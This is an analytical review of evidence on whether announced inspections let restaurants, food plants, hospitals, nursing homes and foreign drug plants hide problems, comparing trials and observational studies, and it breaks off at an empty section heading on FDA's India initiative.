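The abstract does not specify which of the four inspections produced the later results, or whether inspectors gave notice of those inspections. It describes one group as having announced inspections and the other as remaining on unannounced ones, which suggests that the announced group's later results came from announced visits. Kaskela and colleagues also read the trial this way, citing it among the studies in which notice may have concealed a restaurant's true condition. If so, the trial can't distinguish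 lasting improvement from staging, however well the department randomised it.

The types of violation that fell don't settle whether compliance was temporary. Staff can wash their hands and clean a slicer for one day, whereas keeping food cold may require a new refrigerator. Holding temperatures did not improve significantly, which fits temporary compliance. But sanitiser violations did not fall significantly either, even though a kitchen can correct its sanitiser in a few minutes.

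The trial's results also match those from Minneapolis less closely than they first appear to. Cross-contamination improved more than any other critical violation in Minneapolis but did not improve significantly in Salt Lake County. Violations for unclean food equipment fell sharply in Salt Lake County, while the closest category in Minneapolis, unclean food-contact surfaces, rose from 32% of visits to 40%, although that increase could be due to chance. If both studies had measured the same lasting effect, their results would probably be more similar.

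The researchers also modelled the change over time separately in each group instead of comparing the groups directly, which would have been a better test. A significant fall in one group and no significant change in the other do not prove that the groups changed by different amounts, particularly with only about 60 restaurants in each, though an odds ratio of 0.11 makes a real difference plausible.

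In its prize application, Salt Lake Valley Health Department called announced inspections an effective way to deal with violations involving physical facilities and said it addressed behavioural ones through additional training. This was a narrower conclusion than its figures might have suggested, since the trial's largest improvement was in personal hygiene, which is mostly behaviour. The distinction makes sense in principle, because an owner can use the warning to fix a sink but is unlikely to change the cooks' habits in a week. If the hygiene results did come from announced visits, the department may have recognised that good handwashing on the day did not guarantee good handwashing later.

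In a better trial, inspectors would have visited both groups without warning a month or two after the announced visits. The Danish trial of announced and unannounced hospital surveys also covers only what surveyors found during the survey, so it does not show what conditions were like later.

### Does preparation last?

Critics of advance notice object that preparation takes staff away from their ordinary work and that its benefits soon fade. The strongest evidence of fading so far is how quickly nursing homes relax after an inspection. The floors in Minneapolis seem to have followed the same pattern. If a hospital spends weeks rehearsing for a survey and then returns to its old routine, its patients lose staff time during those weeks and gain little from the preparation.

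Kaskela and colleagues tested whether restaurants in Finland did better after an announced visit. Finnish inspectors grade each item they check from A (no violations) to D (a violation that endangers food safety or misleads customers). The researchers looked at whether restaurants had corrected their violations by the next unannounced inspection.

Announcing the first visit made no significant difference to this overall. When the researchers examined each item separately, they found a significant benefit for only one. The odds that a restaurant would keep an A for a particular item were also 1.74 times as high if the first visit had been a surprise. Some of the As earned with notice were probably for temporary compliance.

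These results come from inspection records, not an experiment. Inspectors may have had reasons to announce some visits, and the researchers could not control for those reasons or for the size of the restaurant. They therefore call for controlled trials of announced visits that concentrate on guidance. The study is still a useful comparison with Minneapolis, because the Finnish visits did not follow a programme of in-depth interviews. Notice alone brought little lasting improvement in Finland, while notice with teaching seems to have brought some in Minneapolis. The simplest explanation is that most of the improvement in Minneapolis came from the teaching.

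Surprise visits also lead to repairs. Between 2008 and 2010, Salt Lake County's inspectors made 1,005 follow-up visits, most of them presumably unannounced, to 551 restaurants. They found 86% fewer critical problems and 49% fewer minor ones than at the original inspections. The restaurants knew that someone would be back within about a week and had to pay $100 for the visit, so the figures are weak evidence of how long the repairs lasted. But they do show that an inspector can get a restaurant to fix problems without warning it of the first visit.

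Improvements after surprise visits can fade too. Kaskela and colleagues followed 189 Finnish restaurants that got a C at one unannounced inspection and an A or B at the next. At a third unannounced inspection, 31% were back to a C or D. The objection that the benefits of announced inspections don't last could therefore also be raised against unannounced ones, and research on either is scarce. *Food Safety Interventions*, a 2013 review by Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Environmental Health, found only limited scientific evidence on whether restaurant inspection and education work.

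### Alternating announced and unannounced visits

Defenders of notice can reply that an agency can announce one visit, so that the manager is there to learn, and make the next a surprise, to check whether anything has changed. Minneapolis did this, which gave Reske and colleagues unannounced results to study. Los Angeles County combined inspections that owners requested with unannounced ones. Kaskela and colleagues suggest surprise visits to randomly chosen restaurants within a few months of an announced one, because restaurants that might soon see the inspector again have a reason to keep up their improvements.

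Alternating announced and surprise visits weakens deterrence if the total number of visits stays the same. In the earlier example, surprise visits and a $150,000 penalty were enough to keep a food factory cleaning every day. If the agency announces half of those visits, the factory's expected loss from skipping cleaning also halves and falls below what it saves by skipping, so it cleans only when it has warning.

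A strict rotation is worse still, because after a surprise visit the factory knows that the next one will be announced by letter and can skip cleaning until the letter arrives. An agency can avoid this by varying the order or keeping some chance of a second surprise visit. Minneapolis had a little of this flexibility, since inspectors could adjust the schedule and restaurants with persistent problems could receive extra inspections.

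Some agencies use notice only for certain tasks. An inspector in Missouri told the *Southeast Missourian* ("Health inspectors keep an eye on local restaurants") that the department announces follow-up visits to give restaurants a chance to correct problems. Restaurants that need closer attention write a plan for controlling their risks, and inspectors then spot-check the plan without notice.

Virginia separates teaching from policing more fully. According to the Virginia Department of Health's *Food Safety Inspection Types*, inspectors schedule formal staff training but check for the main risks of foodborne illness without notice. I think this is the best version of the case for notice, because the staff get the training and the restaurant still can't prepare for the checks. It gives up the claim that preparing for an inspection is valuable in itself, but neither restaurant study established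 that claim.

Neither Minneapolis nor Salt Lake County appears to announce routine inspections any more. The City of Minneapolis' *Health inspection reports* describes its health inspections as unannounced, and a restaurant manager told the Minnesota Daily in 2013 that routine visits were always unannounced. A spokesman for Salt Lake County's health department says in *Cockroaches and cold meat*, a KSL.com article, that all its inspections are unscheduled. This doesn't prove that the announced visits had failed. They may have ended because long interviews take up inspectors' time, and Salt Lake County's department was already short of staff when it applied for its prize.

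## Does notice change what inspectors find in restaurants and food plants?

Most health departments give restaurants no formal notice, so researchers have few announced visits to study. In Las Vegas, however, some restaurants get an accidental warning. Many casinos, hotels and shopping malls there house multiple restaurants, and an inspector often checks several in one visit. The first restaurant has little chance to prepare, but staff at the others may hear that an inspector is in the building and have an hour or so to fix problems.

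Makofske used this accident to measure the effect of a short warning. The records came from the Southern Nevada Health District, which inspects every licensed food business, without notice, at least once a year. Its inspectors give five demerits for a critical violation, such as poor handwashing, and three for a major one, such as a dirty chopping board. The district normally gives an A, which the restaurant must display, for ten demerits or fewer, and closes a restaurant that gets more than 40.

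### Comparing each restaurant with itself

The sample covers 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between January 2014 and March 2020. Each restaurant was inspected first at least once and later in the order at least once.

Restaurants averaged 8.4 demerits when they came first and 5.7 when they came later, a difference of 46%. But the restaurants that usually come first may differ from the rest. If inspectors tend to start with the largest kitchen, for example, they will find more violations there because more can go wrong. Makofske therefore compared each restaurant's results when it came first with its results when it came later, and adjusted for the inspector, the time of day and the date. This reduced the difference to 21%, so more than half of the 46% gap came from differences between restaurants.

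| What inspectors recorded | Average when later | Extra when first | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demerits | 5.73 | 1.19 | 21% |
| Critical violations | 0.46 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Major violations | 1.15 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Faults that a reminder to staff can fix | 0.32 | 0.08 | 26% |
| All quickly fixed faults | 0.84 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Structural faults | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5% (not significant) |

The version that Makofske published in a journal in 2021 reports the same 21% and 31%.

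For a single restaurant, the effect is modest. Being inspected first adds about one critical violation per seven inspections, and a restaurant with the average number of demerits would get an A either way. But the restaurants inspected later had very little warning. Their inspections began an average of 84 minutes after the inspector arrived, and some staff probably never heard that an inspector was there. A restaurant with several days' notice could do much more to prepare, so 21% probably underestimates how much formal notice would let restaurants hide.

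### Quickly fixed and structural faults

Makofske sorted violations by how quickly staff could fix them, to test whether the warning explains the difference. The first group contains faults that a manager can often correct with a reminder to staff, such as not washing hands or reusing disposable items. A broader group adds faults that take a little work to fix, such as dirty food-contact surfaces or chemicals stored beside food. Staff cannot fix structural faults, such as a lack of hot water, unsuitable refrigeration equipment or poor pest control, before the inspector finishes next door.

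Both groups of quickly fixed faults were significantly more common when a restaurant came first, while structural faults barely changed, which is the pattern staging would produce. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because inspectors recorded only about one structural fault per five inspections. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in structural faults from a 16% fall to a 26% rise, so the study can't rule out that they rose by the same proportion as the others.

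A short warning can also let a restaurant remove a violation that an inspector would have recorded without fixing its cause. A cook can throw out a tray of warm chicken in a minute, but if the refrigerator is failing, the next tray will get warm too. Makofske classifies food at the wrong temperature as quickly fixed and problems with the refrigerator itself as structural.

The corrections don't seem to have lasted. Over six years, the same restaurants were sometimes inspected first and sometimes later, and on average they did worse when they were inspected first. If a warning had led kitchen staff to wash their hands properly from then on, the restaurant's next surprise inspection should have gone about as well as the one it had prepared for. Reske and colleagues' Minneapolis results look similar for dirty floors, but not for broken equipment, which stayed repaired.

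### Tired inspectors and the order of visits

Inspectors choose the order in which they check restaurants, so they may start with the one they expect to be worst. Comparing each restaurant with itself deals with kitchens that are always bad, but not with one that has recently deteriorated. Makofske made three further checks:

- Adjusting for the restaurant's demerits at its previous inspection left the difference at 1.2 demerits.
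- Dropping visits to a single restaurant, which inspectors might have made because they suspected a problem, also left it at 1.2.
- Keeping only inspections by someone other than the previous inspector, who would know little about the restaurant beyond its record, gave a difference of 1.1.

These checks would not detect cases where an inspector walked into a mall, saw a filthy counter and started there. Makofske did exclude one group of cases where this seemed likely, those in which the inspector began with a separately licensed bar inside a restaurant. Inspectors usually check the restaurant first, so one who began with the bar may have been reacting to something on arrival.

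Inspector fatigue could also produce the result. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, found that food inspectors cite fewer violations later in the working day, and a restaurant that comes later in a visit also tends to come later in the inspector's shift. Makofske therefore repeated the analysis using only later inspections that began within eight hours of the start of the shift, then within seven, and so on down to one. The difference hardly changed, and even under the one-hour limit inspectors found fewer violations in restaurants that had had a chance to prepare. The difference also remained when Makofske dropped later inspections close to the end of a shift, in case inspectors were rushing to get home.

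These checks make the Las Vegas study the strongest evidence on restaurants. Its findings also suggest a cheap remedy, which is to send several inspectors to a mall to inspect different restaurants at the same time. The health district has occasionally done this.

### The earlier Los Angeles County study

Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, had already made a rougher version of the same comparison in Los Angeles County, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 food businesses in shared buildings from October 2015 to March 2018. When a business was the only one inspected in its building that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16% more major critical violations (the most serious kind), than when they inspected several businesses there.

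The county recorded the date of each inspection but not the time, so Makofske couldn't tell which business came first on days with several inspections and had to count them all as having a chance to prepare. The first business actually had no more warning than one inspected alone, so the measured difference between the two groups understates the true one. If inspectors had always checked exactly two businesses on such days, and each was equally likely to come first, a measured difference of 7.75% would mean a true difference of about 17%. With three businesses, it would be about 12%.

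Fatigue could also have exaggerated the result, and Makofske couldn't check for it because the inspection times were missing. An inspector with four kitchens to inspect may look less carefully at the last. The Las Vegas results suggest that fatigue matters little, but they come from a different health department.

Inspectors had an ordinary reason to visit some businesses alone, which makes the results more credible. The county inspects each business one to three times a year, depending on the type of food it sells, so a sushi bar may be due for a visit when the shop next door isn't. About two-thirds of the buildings housed businesses in different risk categories. The results also held after Makofske adjusted for each business's previous score.

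### Scheduled video inspections

In both of these studies, kitchens had to notice the inspector themselves, whereas the video inspections in Maricopa County were by appointment. A drop in violations during a video call could mean that the inspector saw less, so Makofske looked separately at five violations that inspectors check by measurement, including food at the wrong temperature. On the calls, staff had to show the inspector a thermometer reading or a sanitiser test strip.

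Inspectors found 53% fewer of these five violations on the scheduled calls than in kitchens they were still visiting in person. Almost all of the drop appeared at each kitchen's first call, and it disappeared once unannounced visits resumed. The calls are therefore unlikely to have reduced violations by teaching staff, since staff who had learned to keep food cold should have kept doing so.

Businesses in the county also decide before each inspection whether to accept a published grade. They accepted one about 7% more often before video inspections, which is consistent with their knowing they were prepared.

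The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of notice. The person in charge of the kitchen held the thermometer, opened the containers, and could presumably steer the camera away from a bad refrigerator, whereas an inspector on site can choose which tray to test. Some of the 53% may therefore be due to concealment that the video format made easier, and the same amount of notice before an in-person visit might have had a smaller effect.

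### Announced inspections in Finland

Finland offers a direct comparison of announced and unannounced in-person inspections. Its inspectors mostly arrive without notice to see how a business currently operates, according to *About the inspection*, a page from Oiva, the country's public grading system for food businesses. But Kaskela and colleagues found that inspectors had announced about a quarter of first routine inspections in 2017 and 2018, and compared these 1,988 inspections with 6,151 unannounced ones.

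Restaurants got the top grade, A, in 48.5% of announced inspections and 29.4% of unannounced ones. They got a C or D, the two lowest grades, in about 10% of announced inspections and 22% of unannounced ones. Cs and Ds were at least twice as common without notice on all but three of the individual checklist items.

The gap was more than sevenfold for work clothes, displaying the latest inspection report and staff training. An owner with notice can easily hand out clean aprons and put the report on the wall. But the training grade may depend on what the manager tells the inspector, and Kaskela and colleagues suggest that managers are more likely to be present at announced visits. Some of the better grades at announced visits may therefore have been more accurate than those given without notice.

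Quick tidying alone probably would not produce such a wide gap across nearly the whole checklist. In the Salt Lake County trial, only two of five common violations fell significantly. Finnish restaurants may have had enough notice to make real repairs, but the study does not record how much notice inspectors gave. Inspectors may also have announced their visits mainly to restaurants that were already better run.

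Inspectors didn't give notice of second visits at random, but here the bias was in the opposite direction, because the restaurants that got notice had done worse at the first visit. Of those restaurants, 53% had received a C or D, compared with 33% of those that got no notice. They still did better at the second visit, when 10% got a C or D, compared with 18% of the others. Many of these visits were presumably re-inspections, which are supposed to follow a C or D, so the owners would have known exactly what to fix.

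Kaskela and colleagues also adjusted for the first visit's results, the region and the time of year. If the second visit was a surprise, the odds that an item with an A would keep it were 0.41 times what they were if the visit was announced, and the odds that a C would improve were 0.23 times as high. These results are better evidence than the simple comparison of grades because they are adjusted for how each restaurant started out. Inspectors' unrecorded reasons for giving notice could still affect them, so I trust the direction of the Finnish results more than their size.

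### Certification audits of food plants

There is much less evidence on food factories. BRCGS, which grew out of a trade association called the British Retail Consortium, publishes one widely used standard for certifying them. Under its *Global Standard Food Safety Issue 9, Part III*, a factory that passes gets a grade from AA to D, depending on the number and type of faults the auditor finds.

No sound comparison of announced and unannounced certification audits appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from BSI, a certification company. *Improving unannounced audit results* says that BSI's audit data from around the world show that unannounced audits mostly reveal problems with practices and behaviour, such as food residue on equipment, cluttered workstations and poor handwashing, rather than with a factory's systems. This resembles the pattern in Las Vegas, but BSI gives no figures,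 and it sells audits and training.

BSI's account of how auditors work suggests another explanation. In an unannounced audit, the auditor goes to the production area as soon as possible and concentrates on hygiene and housekeeping. Auditors also tend to write up even minor hygiene faults, because they assume the factory looked its best at its last announced audit. They would probably find more dirt this way even if no factory cleaned up specially for audits.

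Comparing the grades from the two kinds of audit wouldn't settle the question, because for years many factories chose which kind they had. By June 2015, about 900 sites had joined the BRC's unannounced programme, according to Food Manufacture's *Supermarkets step up unannounced supplier audits* (2015). Only factories that already had an A or B could sign up, as the consultancy VWA explains in *Would you be prepared for an unannounced BRC audit?*

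Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories that volunteer for unannounced audits have 4 faults each on an ordinary day and the others have 10. If the others fix 4 faults just before an announced audit, and auditors find everything that remains, the announced audits will each record 6 faults and the unannounced ones 4. Staging would have hidden 4 faults at every announced audit, yet factories would still look better in the unannounced audits.

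Some factories could not choose whether their audits were announced. The British supermarket chain Asda began unannounced audits of its suppliers in 2013, and the Co-op, another chain, required them for its own-label manufacturers from July 2016, according to FoodChain ID's *Unannounced Audits to "become norm"*. A researcher could compare these suppliers' grades before and after the change, ideally using suppliers to chains that still allowed announced audits as a comparison group.

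Even then, the choice of auditor could distort the results. *Choosing Certifiers* (Bar and Zheng, 2019) found that manufacturers in the BRC programme were more likely to hire certification companies they perceived as lenient, measured by how often a company had recently given high grades. If a factory changed auditors when it moved to unannounced audits, its new grade would reflect both changes.

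A better comparison should now be possible, because the same factory gets both announced and unannounced audits. Since 2022, certified sites have had to have at least one unannounced audit every three years (BRCGS, 2024). Researchers could compare each factory with itself, as Makofske did with restaurants, and use only audits by the same certification company. They should leave out each factory's first audit, which is normally announced and may go badly because the standard is new to the staff.

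## Does notice change what inspectors find in hospitals and nursing homes?

In the best-designed study of whether notice changes what inspectors find, a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, surveyors recorded almost the same results whether they arrived unexpectedly or on the expected date. This is surprising because hospitals usually get far more warning than a Las Vegas restaurant with an inspector next door, so notice ought to make a bigger difference. The strength of this evidence depends on what the announced hospitals did with their warning and how small a difference the trial could have detected.

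### The Danish trial

From 2010, a national institute surveyed all of Denmark's public hospitals for accreditation on dates it announced beforehand. Doctors complained that preparing for the visits took time away from patients, and the institute paid for a trial to help it decide whether to switch to unannounced surveys.

Ehlers and colleagues recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals and randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. Ten of the 23 were already due for a survey and accepted the trial visit instead, while the other 13 volunteered for an extra one.

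The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its management. Such a meeting normally comes straight after a survey, so every hospital assumed that the surveyors would arrive two days before it. The surveyors arrived then in the announced group, but about three months earlier in the unannounced group.

*Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015), the trial's published plan, explains the secrecy. A hospital that knew it was in the unannounced group might have started preparing at once. The researchers also decided against giving that group two days' notice, because Danish hospitals keep in close touch and could have worked out what was going on.

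A doctor and a nurse, both from outside the hospital's region, carried out each survey over two days. They rated 113 indicators, nearly all about whether staff followed the hospital's guidelines in practice. Most ratings used a four-point scale, and the researchers counted only the top rating as compliant. Every surveyor took part in both announced and unannounced visits.

The surveyors produced 16,202 usable ratings. In the unannounced group, 96.0% of ratings were compliant, compared with 96.5% in the announced group. After adjustment for the mix of indicators, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers also found no significant difference on the safety standards that can decide a hospital's accreditation, such as those for identifying patients and giving out medicines.

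The trial did weaken one argument for notice. Surveyors who arrived early reported no trouble finding the staff or records they needed and said hospital staff had reacted well.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The sample of 16,202 ratings came from only 23 hospitals. Simonsen and colleagues expected about 700 ratings per hospital, since two surveyors would each rate 113 indicators in about three wards. If a hospital is careless about checking patients' identities, both surveyors may well notice it in all three wards. The resulting six poor ratings are evidence about one hospital, so they count for much less than poor ratings from six different hospitals.

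Statisticians describe this overlap with the within-hospital correlation, *ρ*. At 0, two ratings from the same hospital are no more alike than two from different hospitals. At 1, they are identical. If there are *N* ratings in total and *m* per hospital, they contain about as much information as this many independent ratings:

**N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.01 when planning the trial, but calculated 0.11 from the results. With an average of 704 ratings per hospital, the higher correlation raises the denominator from about 8 to about 78.

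| Within-hospital correlation | Equivalent number of independent ratings | Approximate margin of error for the difference | Chance of detecting a rise in non-compliance from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (assumed) | About 2,000 | ±1.7 points | 98% |
| 0.11 (calculated) | About 207 | ±5.2 points | About 27% |

If the correlation was really 0.11, each hospital's ratings were equivalent to only nine independent ones, and the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of non-compliance.

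The reported margin of ±1.9 points is much closer to the first row than to the second. Ehlers and colleagues calculated it by another method, which should allow for the overlap automatically. They repeatedly drew 23 hospitals at random from their sample, allowing the same hospital to be drawn more than once, and measured how much the result varied. But only 78 of their 100 attempts produced an estimate, and the method can be unreliable with so few hospitals, so the true margin may be wider.

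The correlation may also be less of a problem than it looks. Ehlers and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, and statisticians often use a transformed scale for yes-or-no outcomes. With 96% of ratings compliant, a correlation of 0.11 on that scale would be equivalent to a little under 0.02 in the formula above, giving a margin of roughly ±2 points. They seem more likely to have used the transformed scale, because a correlation of 0.11 on the ordinary scale would require hospitals' non-compliance rates to have a standard deviation of about six points around an average below 4%. That could happen only if a few hospitals were far worse than the rest.

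Even the narrower interval is consistent with a substantial effect. Surveyors rated 3.5% of items non-compliant in hospitals given advance notice. The interval's upper limit, an extra 2.5 percentage points, would raise this to 6%, an increase of about 70%. The best estimate, 0.6 points, is an increase of about 17%, close to the 21% rise in demerits that Makofske found when Las Vegas restaurants had no chance to prepare.

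The Danish result therefore doesn't contradict the restaurant studies, because a trial of this size would most likely have shown no significant difference even if notice had the same proportional effect in hospitals.

The two groups differed more in how often surveyors gave the worst rating on the four-point scale, a complete failure to implement the standard. Surveyors gave this rating to 1.28% of items in the unannounced group and 0.90% in the announced group. The researchers did not test this difference separately, and a single bad hospital could account for it.

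### Did the announced hospitals prepare?

The trial also gave hospitals little reason to stage compliance, because the institute had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Taking nurses off the wards to rehearse would only have improved a private report.

Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers in the announced group may have chosen to do nothing, particularly as many people in Danish hospitals already saw accreditation as an administrative burden. They had heard rumours of this but could not confirm it in any region. Before the results were in, Simonsen and colleagues had raised the same concern and added that some hospitals might not believe the announced date. They warned that the trial could underestimate the effect of unannounced surveys.

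Some hospitals in the unannounced group may also have prepared. They knew a survey was coming, and a hospital that started early could have been partly prepared when the surveyors arrived three months ahead of schedule. A record of the hours each hospital spent preparing would have shown whether the two groups differed in more than the survey date.

The trial is good evidence that notice makes little difference in hospitals that are already doing well and face no penalty for a poor result, but it is much weaker evidence about hospitals that could lose their funding.

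### Two days' notice in Australia

An Australian pilot in 2009 suggested the opposite. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) compared the ratings of 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices that had volunteered for a survey at two days' notice with the ratings from each one's last ordinary survey. The healthcare organisations had received four months' notice of their ordinary surveys and the general practices a year's, according to *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Australian hospital regulator.

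The two sets of ratings were broadly similar, but more organisations would have fallen below the accreditation threshold under the short-notice survey. They did worse mainly on clinical standards, with no comparable drop on administrative ones.

This pattern makes sense if hospitals stage compliance. Staff can follow patient handover procedures more carefully for a few days, but committee minutes and written policies look much the same whenever a surveyor asks for them. The pattern resembles the difference between quickly fixed and structural faults in Las Vegas restaurants.

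The design was much weaker than Denmark's, though. Nobody assigned notice at random, and care could have changed since the previous survey. The short-notice surveys also covered only a third of the usual criteria for the 20 organisations and about a quarter of the indicators for the general practices, so surveyors may have examined each one more closely. An organisation that had passed its last survey could only stay above the threshold or fall below it, so if most of the volunteers had passed, chance alone would make the short-notice surveys look stricter.

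The Danish surveyors also used a shortened list, but most of its items were of the kind on which the Australian organisations did worse, so the choice of items doesn't explain why the Danish difference was so small. The lack of consequences or the weaknesses of the Australian comparison might explain it.

### Dutch nursing homes

Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, studied Dutch inspectors who visited the same nursing homes first unannounced and later with notice. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave the inspectors a better understanding of the care residents received. Klerks and colleagues concluded that announced visits were the best way to assess how a home was organised and whether it had the conditions for good care.

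The announced inspection came second, which complicates the comparison. By then a home had been warned and had had a chance to correct whatever the inspectors had criticised, so they should have found fewer risks. They did not, which suggests that notice did little to hide risks. But inspectors who already knew a home's weak points may have gone straight to them and found risks that a newcomer would have missed.

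The two findings about unannounced visits are compatible. An inspector may identify short staffing as a risk on either an announced or an unannounced visit, but see how long residents ordinarily wait for help only on the unannounced one. The count of risks would be the same for both visits.

Klerks and colleagues also searched for earlier research and found only three relevant articles. Hinchcliff and colleagues later found four on accreditation, including both the plan for the Danish trial and its results.

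Their review also describes a study from outside health care, Fiene's 1996 study of American childcare centres, which suggests that averages may hide staging. Inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of centres and compared the results with those of announced inspections from the previous six months. Centres that had done well did about as well again, while those that had done badly did even worse. Chance alone would normally have made the weaker centres' results improve, since centres caught on a bad day tend to do better next time. Those centres may have deteriorated between inspections, but it is also plausible that they had staged more for the announced ones.

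If hospitals behave similarly, a trial in which 96% of ratings are compliant is poorly suited to detecting staging. Most of its hospitals have few problems to hide, and 23 hospitals are too few to analyze the worst performers separately.

### Once the surveyors are in the building

An unannounced inspection prevents a hospital from preparing for that day, but the staff still know they are being watched once the surveyors arrive. A study of deaths in American hospitals suggests that knowing this changes how they treat patients.

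The Joint Commission, which moved to unannounced surveys in 2006, visits each hospital every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used four years of Medicare data from 1,984 hospitals to compare 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after. Hinchcliff and colleagues report that patients in the study who were admitted during survey weeks were slightly less likely to die within 30 days. The difference was statistically significant after adjustment for patients' health and background.

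Comparing each survey week with the weeks around it removes most of the differences between hospitals and between seasons. Preparation is an unlikely explanation because the hospitals did not know the week in advance. Staff seem to have become more careful once surveyors were watching them, a response known as the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals may also have changed which patients they admitted that week in ways the adjustment did not capture.

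The study includes no announced surveys, so it doesn't show whether notice matters. It does suggest that an unannounced survey can also overstate the quality of ordinary care, because staff can comply temporarily during the visit even if the hospital had no time to stage compliance beforehand. Surveyors who stay for several days will probably get the most accurate picture in the first few hours, before word has reached every ward.

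This may be another reason the Danish groups looked so similar. If nurses follow the guidelines more closely whenever a surveyor is on the ward, compliance rises in both groups and the gap between them shrinks. The groups could then have nearly identical results even if care is worse on ordinary days.

The mortality study also has an advantage over the others in this section because its outcome does not come from surveyors. Staff can improve a surveyor's rating by hiding a problem, but fewer deaths suggest that patients received better care. If so, the hospitals were capable of better care than they gave in other weeks.

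*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* provides similar evidence from one hospital's records before and after a survey. Performance rose sharply as the survey approached, dropped immediately afterwards and then levelled off, although some of the improvement remained. At the survey, seven measures fell significantly and only two rose. This pattern is consistent with temporary compliance, but a single hospital can't show how common it is. US nursing homes, which can roughly predict their inspections, follow much the same pattern.

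### Changing the rules before the evidence arrives

The Joint Commission's move to unannounced surveys in 2006 affected many hospitals, but Ehlers and colleagues note that studies of trends in hospital performance have given no clear picture of its effect. When an accreditor changes its practice for all hospitals, researchers have no comparison group, and performance may change for many other reasons at the same time.

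Australia made a similar change more recently. The review by Hinchcliff and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the evidence was too limited to show whether short-notice surveys worked better, and recommended them as a supplement to announced ones. The regulator let hospitals choose short notice from January 2019, then went beyond that recommendation by making it compulsory for all hospitals and day-surgery centres in July 2023. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Fact sheet for consumers* (2023) justifies the change on the grounds that preparing for announced visits distracted hospitals from complying all the time and left assessors less time to see everyday care.

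Most Australian hospitals now get 24 hours' notice, and some remote ones get 48. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Short notice assessments* explains that 24 hours means one full working day, so a hospital told on Monday is assessed from Wednesday, and one told on Friday is assessed from Tuesday. Assessors must spend at least 75% of their time in clinical areas, which is where the 2009 pilot found the difference. Follow-up visits to check corrections are still announced.

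A day's notice is enough for some kinds of staging. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) lists tactics that hospitals may use during accreditation, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty, arranging the timetable to keep assessors away from weak areas, and distracting or befriending the assessors. A manager can change a roster in an afternoon, and staff can distract an assessor without any advance notice.

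Research since the Danish trial has added little. Scanlan and colleagues report that their 2024 review found limited and sometimes conflicting evidence on short-notice assessment. They are now comparing measures such as deaths, infections and falls at two Queensland hospitals in the year before each hospital's first short-notice assessment and the six months after it, but they have no results yet. With two hospitals and no comparison group, they will struggle to separate the effect of short notice from the effect of a staff shortage or a change in funding.

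Australia's accreditation records could support a much larger study. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Assessment outcomes data for hospitals* covers 3,188 assessments of about 1,300 hospitals and day-surgery centres between January 2019 and September 2026. Only 27% of the assessments found every requirement met at the first visit. The standards contain 151 separate requirements, which may explain why this result looks much worse than the Danish ones. A hospital with a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet them all only 22% of the time.

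The published figures combine announced and short-notice assessments, so they can't show whether notice made a difference. But many hospitals must by now have had both kinds, with their accreditation at stake each time. Researchers could compare each hospital's first-visit results before and after July 2023, leaving out hospitals that chose short notice early, since they may have been the most confident. The researchers would still have to allow for general trends in care and changes in how assessors work, but they would have hundreds of hospitals instead of 23.

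## Does notice change what inspectors find at foreign drug plants?

FDA's investigators arrive without warning at almost every American drug plant, but most foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice. FDA makes well over a thousand drug inspections in a normal year, but its records don't show how notice affects what inspectors find, because foreign plants differ from American ones in many other ways and FDA has often reserved surprise visits for plants it already suspected.

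### Long notice abroad, none at home

Foreign plants looked slightly worse than American ones on inspection, even though advance notice may have hidden some of their problems. *Preliminary Findings Indicate Persistent Challenges with FDA Foreign Inspections* (Denigan-Macauley, 2019) reports deficiencies in 64% of foreign inspections and 59% of domestic ones between fiscal years 2012 and 2018.

This doesn't prove notice is harmless. Foreign plants may have been much worse on ordinary days and used the 12 weeks to close part of the gap. They had also faced less pressure to comply. Speaking for FDA, Woodcock (2019) explained in *Securing the U.S. Drug Supply Chain* that until 2012 the law required the agency to inspect American plants every two years but set no such interval for foreign ones.

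A comparison within one country would be fairer, since FDA's staff in India and China gave much less notice than colleagues who flew in from the United States. But FDA's database had no field for the amount of notice until June 2020, so nobody could match notice to results. The China office also gave five business days' notice before a routine inspection but none before a for-cause one, when it already suspected a problem.

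Denigan-Macauley reported opinions from interviews with 18 investigators rather than data. Fourteen saw drawbacks in announcing foreign inspections, and 12 generally preferred unannounced ones. Investigators said plants could use the time to clean up or write new operating procedures. Some said they could still catch serious problems on announced visits, because electronic records show when someone created, changed or deleted an entry. Three saw advantages in notice, for example before FDA approves a new drug, when the plant has to assemble a lot of documents.

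Advance notice can help a plant hide some problems more easily than others, as two of the serious cases in the testimony illustrate. At a plant in India, an investigator saw a live moth floating in raw material and pointed it out, but staff went on using the material. At a plant in Turkey, the company's own tests had repeatedly detected penicillin outside the area where it was made. Penicillin can kill allergic patients if it gets into other drugs. Staff who expect an inspector can remove a moth in seconds, but past test results are much harder to remove, at least if the plant keeps honest records.

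### The India initiative

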